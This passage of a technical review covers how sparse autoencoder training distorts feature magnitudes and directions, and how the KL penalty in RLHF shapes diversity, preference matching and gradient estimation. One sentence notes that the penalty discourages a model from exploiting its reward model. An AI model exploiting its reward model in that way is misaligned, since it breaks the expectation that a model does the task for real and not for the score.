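‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the positive gate scores) + ‖x − x̂_frozen‖²

The first term trains the magnitudes and the dictionary. The second penalises the scores because a gate that is either open or shut has no useful gradient. This penalty alone would only push scores down, so the third term trains the positive scores to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy prevents the penalised scores from altering the dictionary, and performance fell when the researchers unfroze it. The third term is also essential in at least one later variant. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, built a version whose features can take negative values, and 98 percent of its features stopped firing without this term.

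In the one-feature example with λ = 1, the gate score for an input of 1 settles at 1/2. The penalty shrinks the score by the same amount as before, but the gate uses only the score's sign, and the magnitude path returns the full 1. For an input of 0.4, the gate stays closed. The Gated SAE therefore has the same cut-off as the L1 version, λ/2, but leaves larger inputs unchanged.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on language models with up to 7 billion parameters and found a γ of about 1. The Gated SAEs needed about half as many firing features as standard SAEs to reconstruct activations equally faithfully, even though the standard SAEs were given 50 percent more features to offset the extra compute used to train the gated ones. The evidence that gated features are easier to understand is weaker. Human raters, who did not know which type of SAE a feature came from, scored them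 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to 0.26.

### TopK and JumpReLU

Another approach is to drop the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of firing features in advance, so the loss can be the reconstruction error alone, with no penalty that training could reduce by lowering the features' strengths. Choosing k also replaces the search for a suitable λ.

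JumpReLU uses a threshold θ for each feature instead of a fixed count. It leaves values above θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The encoder of a Gated SAE with shared directions is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder, and in the example above its threshold is 0.5. When θ is learned directly, training has to approximate its gradient because the output jumps at the threshold.

Gao and colleagues compared these designs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. All of them beat the standard SAE when the same number of features fired. TopK did best overall, although its reconstruction error was about the same as the Gated SAE's.

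### Refitting the magnitudes

Gao and colleagues ran the refit test with the decoder frozen as well, because a better reconstruction doesn't prove that shrinkage was the problem. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, feature strengths tended to rise. In TopK models, they changed less and in no consistent direction. The reconstruction improved in both.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reported the refit results in the first section. It repeated the test in July 2026 on a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Both dictionaries had 128 directions and used about four per input.

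| Training | Reduction in error after refitting | Average change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 64.8% | −0.05% |

TopK's large gain in accuracy has another source. A single pass through an encoder rarely finds the best strengths for each input, and refitting corrects strengths that are too high as well as those that are too low. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured this encoder error on synthetic data with 3,072 known features. Keeping each trained dictionary fixed and solving for the strengths one input at a time raised the correlation with the true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98 for standard SAEs and from 0.86 to 0.95 for TopK.

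Refitting repaired more in the toy model than in real language models. In the toy model, the average error before refitting was 0.0143 with L1 and 0.0106 with TopK. The reductions in the table bring these down to about 0.0013 and 0.0037, so L1 ends up with the smaller error. But refitting cannot change the directions a dictionary has learned, and L1's directions matched only 77 percent of the 22 well-represented features, while TopK's matched all of them. In real language models, Gao and colleagues found that refitting closed only part of the gap in reconstruction.

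### What rescaling cannot repair

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how much of the Gated SAE's advantage comes from removing shrinkage. They trained a standard SAE with the L1 penalty, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and then learned a new scale and shift for each feature's magnitude. The result has the same architecture as a Gated SAE and differs only in how it was trained.

The correction removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage at a given number of firing features. The rest must come from better directions, since the directions were the only thing the correction could not change. Correcting the magnitudes after training therefore leaves most of the L1 penalty's damage in place. This ablation used a one-layer language model, but Gao and colleagues also saw incomplete repair in larger models, which supports the same conclusion.

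The penalty can distort the feature directions because it depends on how the dictionary divides an input among features. Suppose "red" and "triangle" correspond to two directions at right angles, and an input contains both with strength 1. Using two separate features gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions needs a strength of √2, which gives a penalty of only about 1.41λ. If red triangles are common enough, training can lower the loss by learning a direction for the combination. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same example to illustrate feature composition, a known fault in which one feature represents a combination of independent concepts.

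A further experiment suggests that the encoder causes more of the damage than the decoder's directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the trained encoders and used a stronger search algorithm to choose features from each decoder's dictionary. With this method, the gated dictionaries were only slightly better than the standard ones at most levels of sparsity. The best standard dictionary nearly equalled the best gated one, but it came from an SAE trained with a weak penalty, in which about 99 features fired per input instead of about 20. Standard dictionaries trained with a stronger penalty were often worse, even when the search could use only ten features. A weak penalty can therefore produce a good dictionary, but with an encoder that fires too many features.

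Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, keeps the shrunken values out of the dictionary update. For each input, it solves a lasso problem to select features, then refits their strengths without the penalty. It uses these refitted values to update the dictionary. Across 16 synthetic settings, ConSDL recovered the true directions and strengths almost perfectly, including in settings with large dictionaries where ordinary SAEs failed. On real vision and language models, dictionaries from separate training runs agreed 17.6 percent better than the average of six SAE methods, and the strengths agreed 35.9 percent better. These gains can't be attributed to refitting alone, because ConSDL also replaces the encoder and discourages features that fire together from pointing in similar directions. Unlike the usual encoder, it needs an iterative calculation for every input.

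### When pressure on magnitude helps

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a case showing that the penalty's effect on magnitudes can also be useful.

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 several times, changing only the random starting point, and ranked the features by how much worse the language model predicted text when they removed each one. They counted a feature as shared if another run had learned a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Only 6.4 percent of the 50 most important features were shared, compared with 45.8 percent of the whole dictionary. When they added an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.3 to the TopK loss, the shared portion of the top 50 rose to 94.9 percent. The reconstruction error and the average number of firing features barely changed, with the latter going from 64.0 to 63.5.

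Their explanation starts from a few extremely large activations, which put about 97 percent of GPT-2's activation variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one feature that points along it, or with two features that are each 60 degrees away from it on opposite sides, so that their sideways parts cancel. TopK has enough features available for either solution, and both give a perfect reconstruction, so the outcome depends on the random initialisation. The L1 penalty favours the single feature, because reconstructing a length of 1 takes a total strength of 1 with that feature and 2 with the pair. In general, the total is lowest when every firing feature points straight at the target. The same arithmetic favours a merged "red triangle" feature, but here it selects one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally well.

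The trained dictionaries were less tidy than the example, because one aligned feature did not simply replace the features only partly aligned with the dominant direction. With the penalty, these partly aligned features still made up 73 percent of the top 50, and their total number rose from 65 to about 1,300, though they became much more consistent between runs.

The same problem affected Gated SAEs, whose penalty has no effect on the parameters that set only magnitudes. On GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 was 11 percent, and a penalty of 0.3 on the output strengths raised it to 98 percent. This gain came from the pressure on magnitudes that the Gated SAE was designed to remove. In a further test with a coefficient of 0.1, Delisle and Tan let the added penalty update only some of the parameters. Sharing was 89 percent when the penalty updated only the magnitude scales and biases, and 10 percent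 when it updated only the shared encoder.

This is good evidence against treating every effect on magnitude as damage, but it doesn't support a return to strong L1 penalties. Across the whole GPT-2 dictionary, sharing rose only from 45.8 to 57.3 percent. In Pythia-1.4B, another language model, a coefficient of 0.1 raised sharing among the top 50 from 10 to 94 percent with almost no harm. A coefficient of 10 left about 8 features firing instead of 64 and more than doubled the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction. The safe range also depends on the training set-up. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs with clipped gradients, the coefficient of 0.3 that had worked well before made nearly all features stop firing.

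Another remedy, which needs no penalty, is to remove the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. When Delisle and Tan did this in the affected models, sharing among the top 50 rose from between 4 and 39.5 percent to between 73 and 99.5 percent, and the reconstruction of everything else improved. This is more direct than a penalty when a known direction causes the ambiguity. An L1 penalty may still be useful for ambiguities that nobody has identified.

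### Fixed budgets and dead features

TopK gives every token the same number of features, however complicated the token is, which Gao and colleagues call probably suboptimal. A variant called BatchTopK instead sets the total for a whole batch of tokens, so some can use more features than others. TopK also adapts to the value of k used in training, and reconstruction gets substantially worse if k is later made much larger.

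Many features may also stop firing for good. A feature that never makes the top k receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so that error can't revive it. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 percent in an SAE with 16 million features by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to predict the remaining error.

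In one comparison by Wieciech and colleagues, 84 percent of a Gated SAE's features were dead, compared with almost none in a version half the size that let each feature take both positive and negative values.

### Feature absorption

A sparsity penalty can also distort which features fire. *Tree SAE* describes a feature that should fire on every female name. If the dictionary also contains a feature for "Lily", the general feature may stop firing on that name and come to mean "female name except for Lily". Researchers call this feature absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) attributes it to the penalty being higher when both the general and the specific feature fire than when only one does. The "Lily" feature can represent both concepts on its own if its direction tilts towards "female name". Someone who uses the general feature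 to find female names will then miss every occurrence of "Lily".

The opposite can happen too. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the term "absorption" for a dictionary that keeps a general feature such as "fruit" and loses the specific ones for apples, bananas and pears. It derives the price at which this becomes the cheaper code:

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of specific concepts present, and α is the size of what distinguishes each from the general one. The formula follows from a penalty of λ for each feature that fires. Using only the general feature reduces the total penalty by (k − 1)λ but adds an error of α² for each of the k concepts. When α = 0.5, using only the general feature becomes better above λ = 0.5 for two concepts and above about λ = 0.25 for many, so a large family loses its specific features at a lower λ than a small one.

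Both incentives remain after shrinkage is removed, because Gated and TopK SAEs still limit how many features fire. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats recovering the true dictionary as a separate question from shrinkage, since correlated inputs can leave several dictionaries plausible even when the magnitudes are right. The refit test cannot detect absorption either, because it doesn't change which features are active, so the "female name" feature stays at zero on "Lily".

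## The KL penalty: one coefficient sets both closeness and sharpness

In RLHF, the KL penalty's coefficient β controls both how far the policy can move from the reference policy and how sharply it concentrates on the answers with the highest rewards, so a developer can't set the two separately. The lasso's λ similarly controls both which variables stay in the model and how much their coefficients shrink.

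The most basic use of the KL penalty is to keep the text readable. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trained the small language model OPT-1.3B with a regularizer that ignores the reference policy. Its answers no longer resembled human writing. Their perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the tokens of a text are, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. The difference was much smaller for the larger Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity was 7.15 with that regularizer and 5.48 with the KL penalty.

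The penalty also discourages the model from exploiting the reward model, so *SAGE*, a method for training reasoning models, modifies the penalty instead of removing it.

The KL penalty is also used to limit forgetting. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a model with one old and one new behaviour. If the two never overlap and training imitates examples of only the new one, keeping a share w of the old behaviour adds log(1/(1 − w)) to the loss, so the loss is lowest when the model drops the old behaviour entirely. Minimising the reverse KL divergence from a target that contains both behaviours preserves the old one. However, they show that with one recent training method, a weak KL penalty still lets the policy abandon the behaviour with the lower reward.

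### Deriving the optimum

The first section gave the best policy without a proof. For a single prompt, the objective is

sum over y of π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β × sum over y of π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

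π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last part depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the one best policy. This assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the optimum.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training with a KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution, π*. Examining π* is therefore the first step in finding out whether such training preserves variety.

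### Two effects of β

For any two answers a and b, Z cancels and leaves

log( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = log( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

Suppose the reference policy assigns equal probability to responses *a* and *b*, and 60 percent of people prefer *a*. A reward model that fits this preference scores *a* higher than *b* by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With β = 1, the trained policy makes *a* 1.5 times as likely as *b*, which reproduces the 60/40 split. With β = 0.1, *a* becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as *b*, a split of about 98/2.

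At β = 0.1, the more extreme policy scores higher overall because its gain in reward exceeds the added penalty. Going from 60/40 to 98/2 raises the average reward by about 0.155. The KL divergence rises by about 0.59, but multiplying by β adds only 0.059 to the penalty.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the general rule that if a share p of people prefer an answer to the only alternative, the trained policy gives that answer a probability proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β). They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so p is raised to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split in preferences becomes 99.9999 percent against 0.0001 percent.

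With an even reference, answer a leads at every β, and β changes only the size of the lead. With an uneven reference, β can also change which answer leads. Suppose the reference policy gives answer a only 10 percent. At β = 1 the trained policy gives it 14 percent, so the answer that most people like less stays ahead. At β = 0.1 the trained policy gives answer a 86 percent. The order reverses where the two terms in the formula cancel, at β = 0.405 / log 9, or about 0.18. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed a reversal of this kind in a simulation. They predicted it at β = 0.132, and the policy's favored answer changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

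No single β can reproduce people's preferences on every prompt. A 60/40 split requires a β of about 0.16 with the 10/90 reference and a β of 1 with the even reference.

### Reward scale changes the penalty

Scaling every reward up has the same effect as scaling β down by the same factor, because only the ratio r/β appears in π*. Xiao and colleagues therefore divide the rewards by β in their experiments instead of multiplying the penalty by it. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change π*, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z.

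A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward model. If an overconfident reward model doubles the gap to 0.81, which corresponds to a 69/31 preference, then with the same even reference and β = 0.1, the policy gives the favoured answer 99.97 percent of the time instead of 98. A team that replaces its reward model but keeps the same β may change the strength of the penalty without noticing.

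In GRPO, the effective strength of the KL penalty can differ between prompts. Dividing the rewards but not the KL penalty by the group's standard deviation is equivalent, at any given update, to multiplying β by that standard deviation. If a program marks half the answers in a group as right, the factor is 0.5. If it marks only one of 16 as right, the factor is about 0.24, so the penalty is weaker relative to the original reward.

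### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues trace lost diversity to the reference policy. They call a policy preference matching if its probabilities equal those implied by the reward model:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / sum of exp(r) over all answers

Standard RLHF achieves this only if β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. Otherwise the reference policy's biases carry over. If it gives an answer a probability of 1 percent and people prefer that answer 60 to 40, training with β = 1 raises the probability to only 1.5 percent. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the trained policy assigns almost no probability to the answers a minority prefers.

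To see how common this is, they generated two answers per prompt and compared their probabilities. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference policy often gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect differences in length are responsible, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability. If so, the gap in probability is weaker evidence about opinions. Many texts can express the same opinion, and a long text can be far less probable than a short one even if its opinion is common.

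Their remedy comes from asking which regularizer R would make the optimum match preferences. The task is to maximise the sum of πᵢ × (rᵢ + R(πᵢ)) over all answers. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ)

has the same value for every answer. Matching also requires rᵢ to equal log πᵢ plus a constant. Substituting this and integrating gives

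R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants do not affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the matching regularizer is an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 1.

The entropy bonus made OPT-1.3B's output unreadable because it rewards spreading probability over all possible strings of tokens, nearly all of which are meaningless. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply it only to text to which the reference policy assigns a high enough probability, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

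The measure of success was the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's over pairs of answers. With β = 1, the new method lowered this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. For OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68.

The Llama model's answers also became longer, from 108 to 254 tokens on average, and their perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 and was lower than that of standard RLHF in all nine settings tested. If the entropy figures are averages per token, as their size suggests, the longer answers may still vary more as a whole. The experiment shows better agreement with the reward model, but it doesn't show that the answers became more diverse.

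### Separate coefficients for entropy and cross-entropy

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference policy but divide the penalty in two:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = cross-entropy of π and π_ref − entropy of π

The cross-entropy is the average of −log π_ref over the policy's own answers. It is high when the policy writes things that the reference policy finds unlikely. The entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. Standard RLHF multiplies both by β. Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own coefficient, α:

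maximise: average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The optimum is then

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp( r(y) / α )

Now α alone sets how sharply the policy responds to reward, and the ratio β/α sets the weight of the reference policy. Setting α = β gives the ordinary KL penalty, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the matching regularizer. The table shows the probability of the answer that 60 percent of people prefer.

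| Setting | Reference gives it 50% | Reference gives it 10% |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 60% | 14% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| Separate coefficients, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 55% |
| Entropy alone, α = 1 | 60% | 60% |

Their experiments use a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model and has the same optimum as RLHF. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B models with β = 0.1 and raised α step by step. The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the temperature, which flattens the distribution over each next token but soon produces nonsense. The separate coefficients gave a better trade-off than a higher temperature on all nine combinations of three quality and three diversity measures. They also beat more refined sampling methods on six of the nine.

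Variety helped on the hardest problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. The new method beat ordinary DPO on these by 10 percent when the model had 128 attempts per problem, and it beat DPO with a raised temperature by 4 percent. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. In multiple-choice tests, ordinary DPO left the model more overconfident than before training, and a larger α reversed this without reducing accuracy.

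Performance was best with α somewhere between β and 1, where α = 1 would represent preferences proportionally. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may be one reason. Raters disagreed on 37 percent of the comparisons in one of their datasets. Much of that disagreement was probably chance, in which case a sharper policy works somewhat like a majority vote. Because these runs used DPO, they provide evidence about the objective but not about how reinforcement learning behaves before it reaches the optimum.

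### When the optimum has only one answer

Mode collapse occurs when a policy produces only one or a few of several good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that π* itself is often this narrow, so even perfect training would destroy diversity. They identify two causes.

When β is low, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. With β = 0.001, a reportedly common value, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as an otherwise equal answer.

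When two answers earn the same reward, as all correct answers do in RLVR, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference policy. A correct answer that was 15 times less likely than another stays 15 times less likely, whatever the value of β.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good but rare answers. It picks the good answer z that the reference policy finds most likely and gives every good answer y the reward

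r(z) + β × ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

Suppose β = 0.1 and two correct answers have reference probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. The common answer keeps its reward of 1 and the rare one gets 1.22, which is just enough to make them equally likely under the optimal policy.

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split and still learned the required format.

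The results on open-ended questions are less clear. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on user conversations and tested on how many meaningfully different answers it gave. The count was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 4.14 with MARA, each with a standard error of about 0.25, so these differences could easily be chance. A version of MARA with a forward KL penalty, which averages over the reference policy's answers, reached 4.62. Under every method, a diversity measure based on meaning fell while variety of wording rose. GRPO did not clearly cause a collapse in diversity here, so MARA had little to repair. On a reward model not used in training, GRPO scored 1.32, MARA 1.45 and the forward version 1.60.

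### Evidence that the penalty protects diversity

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. As a simplified form of planning, they trained a very small, one-layer language model to find paths through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, accuracy on the training pairs reached 100 percent, but the number of different correct paths kept falling until the model produced only one for each pair of points. Further training then reduced accuracy on new pairs.

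With a KL penalty, the model kept finding many paths, but its training accuracy stayed lower. A larger coefficient strengthened both effects. According to the paper's analysis, if the original model gives a valid step a low probability, the penalty keeps that probability from vanishing but also from rising much. The penalty is therefore useful for diversity only if the original model is already reasonably capable.

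*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and concludes that a KL penalty rules out mode collapse, because π* gives some probability to every answer that the reference policy allows. The premise is correct, but that probability can be too small for the answer to ever be sampled in practice. In the 60/40 example with β = 0.01, the minority answer keeps a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

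### Collapse from maximising expected reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame neither the KL penalty nor its absence, but the practice of maximising average reward. An answer contributes to that average in proportion to its current probability, so answers that are already common receive larger updates. In a simplified model of training, they show that

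rate of change of log( p_a / p_b ) = p_a × A_a − p_b × A_b

where p is an answer's probability and A its advantage. Suppose that two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the rest. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, but the terms on the right are 0.15 and 0.10, so the more common answer pulls ahead.

Sinha and colleagues describe this as exponential growth that ends in certain collapse. The growth is much slower between equally good answers. As wrong answers disappear, both advantages approach zero, and so does the difference between them that drives the two answers apart.

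They also state that the result holds with or without KL regularization, as long as the objective remains expected reward. But with a KL penalty, the objective is no longer expected reward alone. For any β above zero, exact training targets π*, which keeps equally good answers in the same ratio as the reference policy. Elsewhere they say that the penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning, which is easier to defend.

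The remedy divides an answer's reward by the share of its group that reached the same outcome. If 12 of 16 answers reach one correct outcome and 4 reach another, the rewards become 1.33 and 4. The resulting policy favours outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region despite an entropy bonus, while the corrected version covered all four. The corrected version's distance from the intended distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO. On a four-dimensional grid the difference was much smaller, with distances of 0.00037 for the corrected version and 0.00052 for GRPO. The method requires a rule for when two answers count as the same outcome, which is simple on a grid and harder for free text.

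In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, both answers earned the same reward, so π* should have kept the original model's ratio between them. π* would collapse almost completely only if the original model already favoured one answer extremely strongly. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model favoured, but π* cannot explain any runs that settled on 2. Feedback during training and chance in the sampled answers probably caused part of the collapse, since a small β does little to pull the policy back towards the original model.

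### Different yardsticks and real disagreements

Much of the dispute comes from comparing the trained policy with different standards. The table applies each standard to an example in which the reference policy is split 50/50, preferences are split 60/40, and training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 gives a policy split 98/2.

| Source | Yardstick | Split it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | The reward model's own preferences | 60/40 |
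| Slocum and colleagues | The share of people who prefer each answer | 60/40 |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Equal probability for all good answers | 50/50 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Probability in proportion to reward | Depends on where the reward scale has its zero |
| Wang and colleagues | Training without a KL penalty | 100/0 |

A policy at 98/2 is more diverse than one at 100/0 but much less diverse than one at 60/40. Wang and colleagues, who find that the penalty preserves diversity, and Slocum and colleagues, who name it as a cause of lost diversity, can therefore both be right. More accurately, the entropy inside the KL penalty protects diversity, but at the usual values of β it is too weak to offset the reward.

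Researchers disagree about whether replacing reverse KL with another divergence would help. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to reverse KL, which it calls mode-seeking, and proposes an approximation to forward KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also recommend replacing reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the mode-seeking intuition comes from models that are too simple. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks will settle on one peak under reverse KL and stretch over both under forward KL, but a model flexible enough to represent both peaks can match the target under either divergence. They also show that a forward KL penalty on distance from the reference policy has a different optimum from a reverse KL penalty, but that this optimum can be just as narrow. Xiao and colleagues prove that a family of alternative divergences also passes on the reference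 policy's bias.

It is still unclear how flexible language models are in this sense. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent π* exactly, so training can only reach imperfect policies. Suppose one such policy gives varied answers, is right 95 percent of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.5 from the reference policy. Another always gives the same correct answer and has a divergence of 5. The repetitive policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.011, so a low β can cause collapse even if π* is diverse. This is a theoretical prediction, but it gives a reason why the choice of divergence could matter in practice.

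The sources also differ on how much diversity is worth having. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the entropy higher than was useful. When a problem has one correct answer and the policy has found it, a narrow policy does little harm. On a question of opinion, a policy at 98/2 misrepresents the people whose preferences it learned from, and Xiao and colleagues call for preference matching only on such prompts.

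## How the KL penalty is computed and what that changes

Training code estimates the KL divergence from a few sampled answers, although the previous section treated the penalty as a known number. Computing it exactly for whole answers is infeasible because the average runs over every answer the policy could give. Current models have vocabularies of 130,000 tokens or more, which allows over 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ answers of 1,024 tokens. Depending on how the code uses the samples, the penalty can lose its effect or even push the policy away from the reference.

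### The K1 and K3 estimators

Both estimators work one token at a time. For the token yₜ that the policy wrote at position t, let

rₜ = π_ref(yₜ | prompt and earlier tokens) / π(yₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)

The estimates for that token are

K1ₜ = −log rₜ

K3ₜ = rₜ − 1 − log rₜ

and adding them up over the tokens gives the estimate for the answer. Both are unbiased, meaning that their average over the policy's own answers equals the reverse KL divergence. The extra part of K3 doesn't change the average, because rₜ averages to 1 over the policy's own tokens.

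Suppose an answer is a single token, the reference policy is split 50/50 between two tokens, and the trained policy is split 60/40. K1 is then 0.18 for the first token and −0.22 for the second, while K3 is 0.016 for the first and 0.027 for the second. Both average 0.020, but K3 varies far less and is never negative, so many developers prefer it. K3 varies less only when the two policies are close. If the trained policy is split 90/10, the two estimators vary about equally.

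*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that rounding errors can also distort both estimates when the policies are very close, though it doesn't measure how this affects training.

### A correct value with the wrong gradient

The KL estimate can go in either the reward or the loss. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual RLHF setup, in which the reward model's score comes at the end of the answer and each token receives a K1 penalty. This penalty is part of the reward, and training treats it as a fixed number. GRPO instead puts K3 in the loss, which the software differentiates directly.

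To see why the place matters, write k(y) for the estimate on answer y. The divergence is the sum of π(y) × k(y) over all answers. Changing the model's parameters changes both factors, so the gradient has two parts:

gradient of KL = average of [ gradient of k(y) ] + average of [ k(y) × gradient of log π(y) ]

Differentiating a KL estimate in the loss captures only how the estimate changes for the sampled answers, because the software treats those answers as fixed and ignores the change in their probabilities. An estimate in the reward accounts only for that change in probabilities. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that several open-source projects differentiate the estimate in the loss and so don't compute the intended gradient.

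For K1, the first part is zero. The reference policy is frozen, so the gradient of K1 is just the gradient of log π(y), which equals the gradient of π(y) divided by π(y). Averaging multiplies by π(y) again, and leaves

sum over y of [ gradient of π(y) ] = gradient of [ sum over y of π(y) ] = gradient of 1 = 0

K1 in the loss therefore gives no restraint, and K1 in the reward gives the whole gradient.

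In the 90/10 example, let p, the probability of the more common answer, be the model's only parameter. The true gradient of the divergence with respect to p is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. It is positive, so a training step that reduces the divergence lowers p. With K1 in the loss, nine samples in ten give a gradient of 1.11 and the tenth gives −10. These cancel on average but rarely within one small batch, and a larger β multiplies any remainder.

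| Version | Average gradient (correct: 2.20) | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | Correct pull towards the reference |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Noise only |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | Push away from the reference |
| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | Pull towards the reference, twice too strong |

K3 fails in the reward because it is never negative. The penalty is 0.14 for the common answer and 2.39 for the rare one, which the policy already gives too little probability. Because the rare answer's penalty is larger, training lowers its probability further. K1 gives the rare answer a penalty of −1.61, which acts as a bonus and raises its probability.

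An estimator can also give the wrong value but the right gradient. K2, which is half the square of K1, averages 0.28 in this example instead of 0.37, but Tang and Munos show that differentiating it gives exactly the right gradient. The KL value on a training dashboard is therefore not enough to confirm that the penalty works.

### What K3 in the loss optimises

Tang and Munos call the restraint that K3 provides in the loss incidental. K3 is K1 plus the term rₜ − 1, added only to reduce variance. K1 contributes nothing in the loss, so all of the restraint comes from that term. Doubling the term would double the restraint without changing the average value of the estimate.

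The pull is that of a forward KL penalty. For an answer treated as a single choice, the best policy is then no longer the exponential reweighting of the previous section but

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with an even reference, a 60/40 preference and β = 0.1, reverse KL leads to a 98/2 split. This formula gives 89/11. Both favour the same answer, but they differ in how much probability it gets.

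When answers have many tokens, using K3 in the loss applies a forward KL penalty to the next-token distribution at each position in the text the policy generated. Tang and Munos note that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any standard divergence between distributions over whole answers, so the formula is only a guide.

The difference matters more the further the policy has moved. At 60/40, the correct gradient is 0.405 and K3's is 0.417. Tang and Munos found the same pattern in training. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with β = 0.001. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward for the same drift. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so it started much further from its target. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 made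 little progress.

### Training with each version

Shah and colleagues first checked the gradients in a model small enough to calculate them exactly. The model generates strings of zeros and ones, and two parameters set how the probability of a one depends on the number of ones so far. In 200 trials of 1,000 strings each, only K1 in the reward had a gradient with little bias, while K3 in the reward had the most bias.

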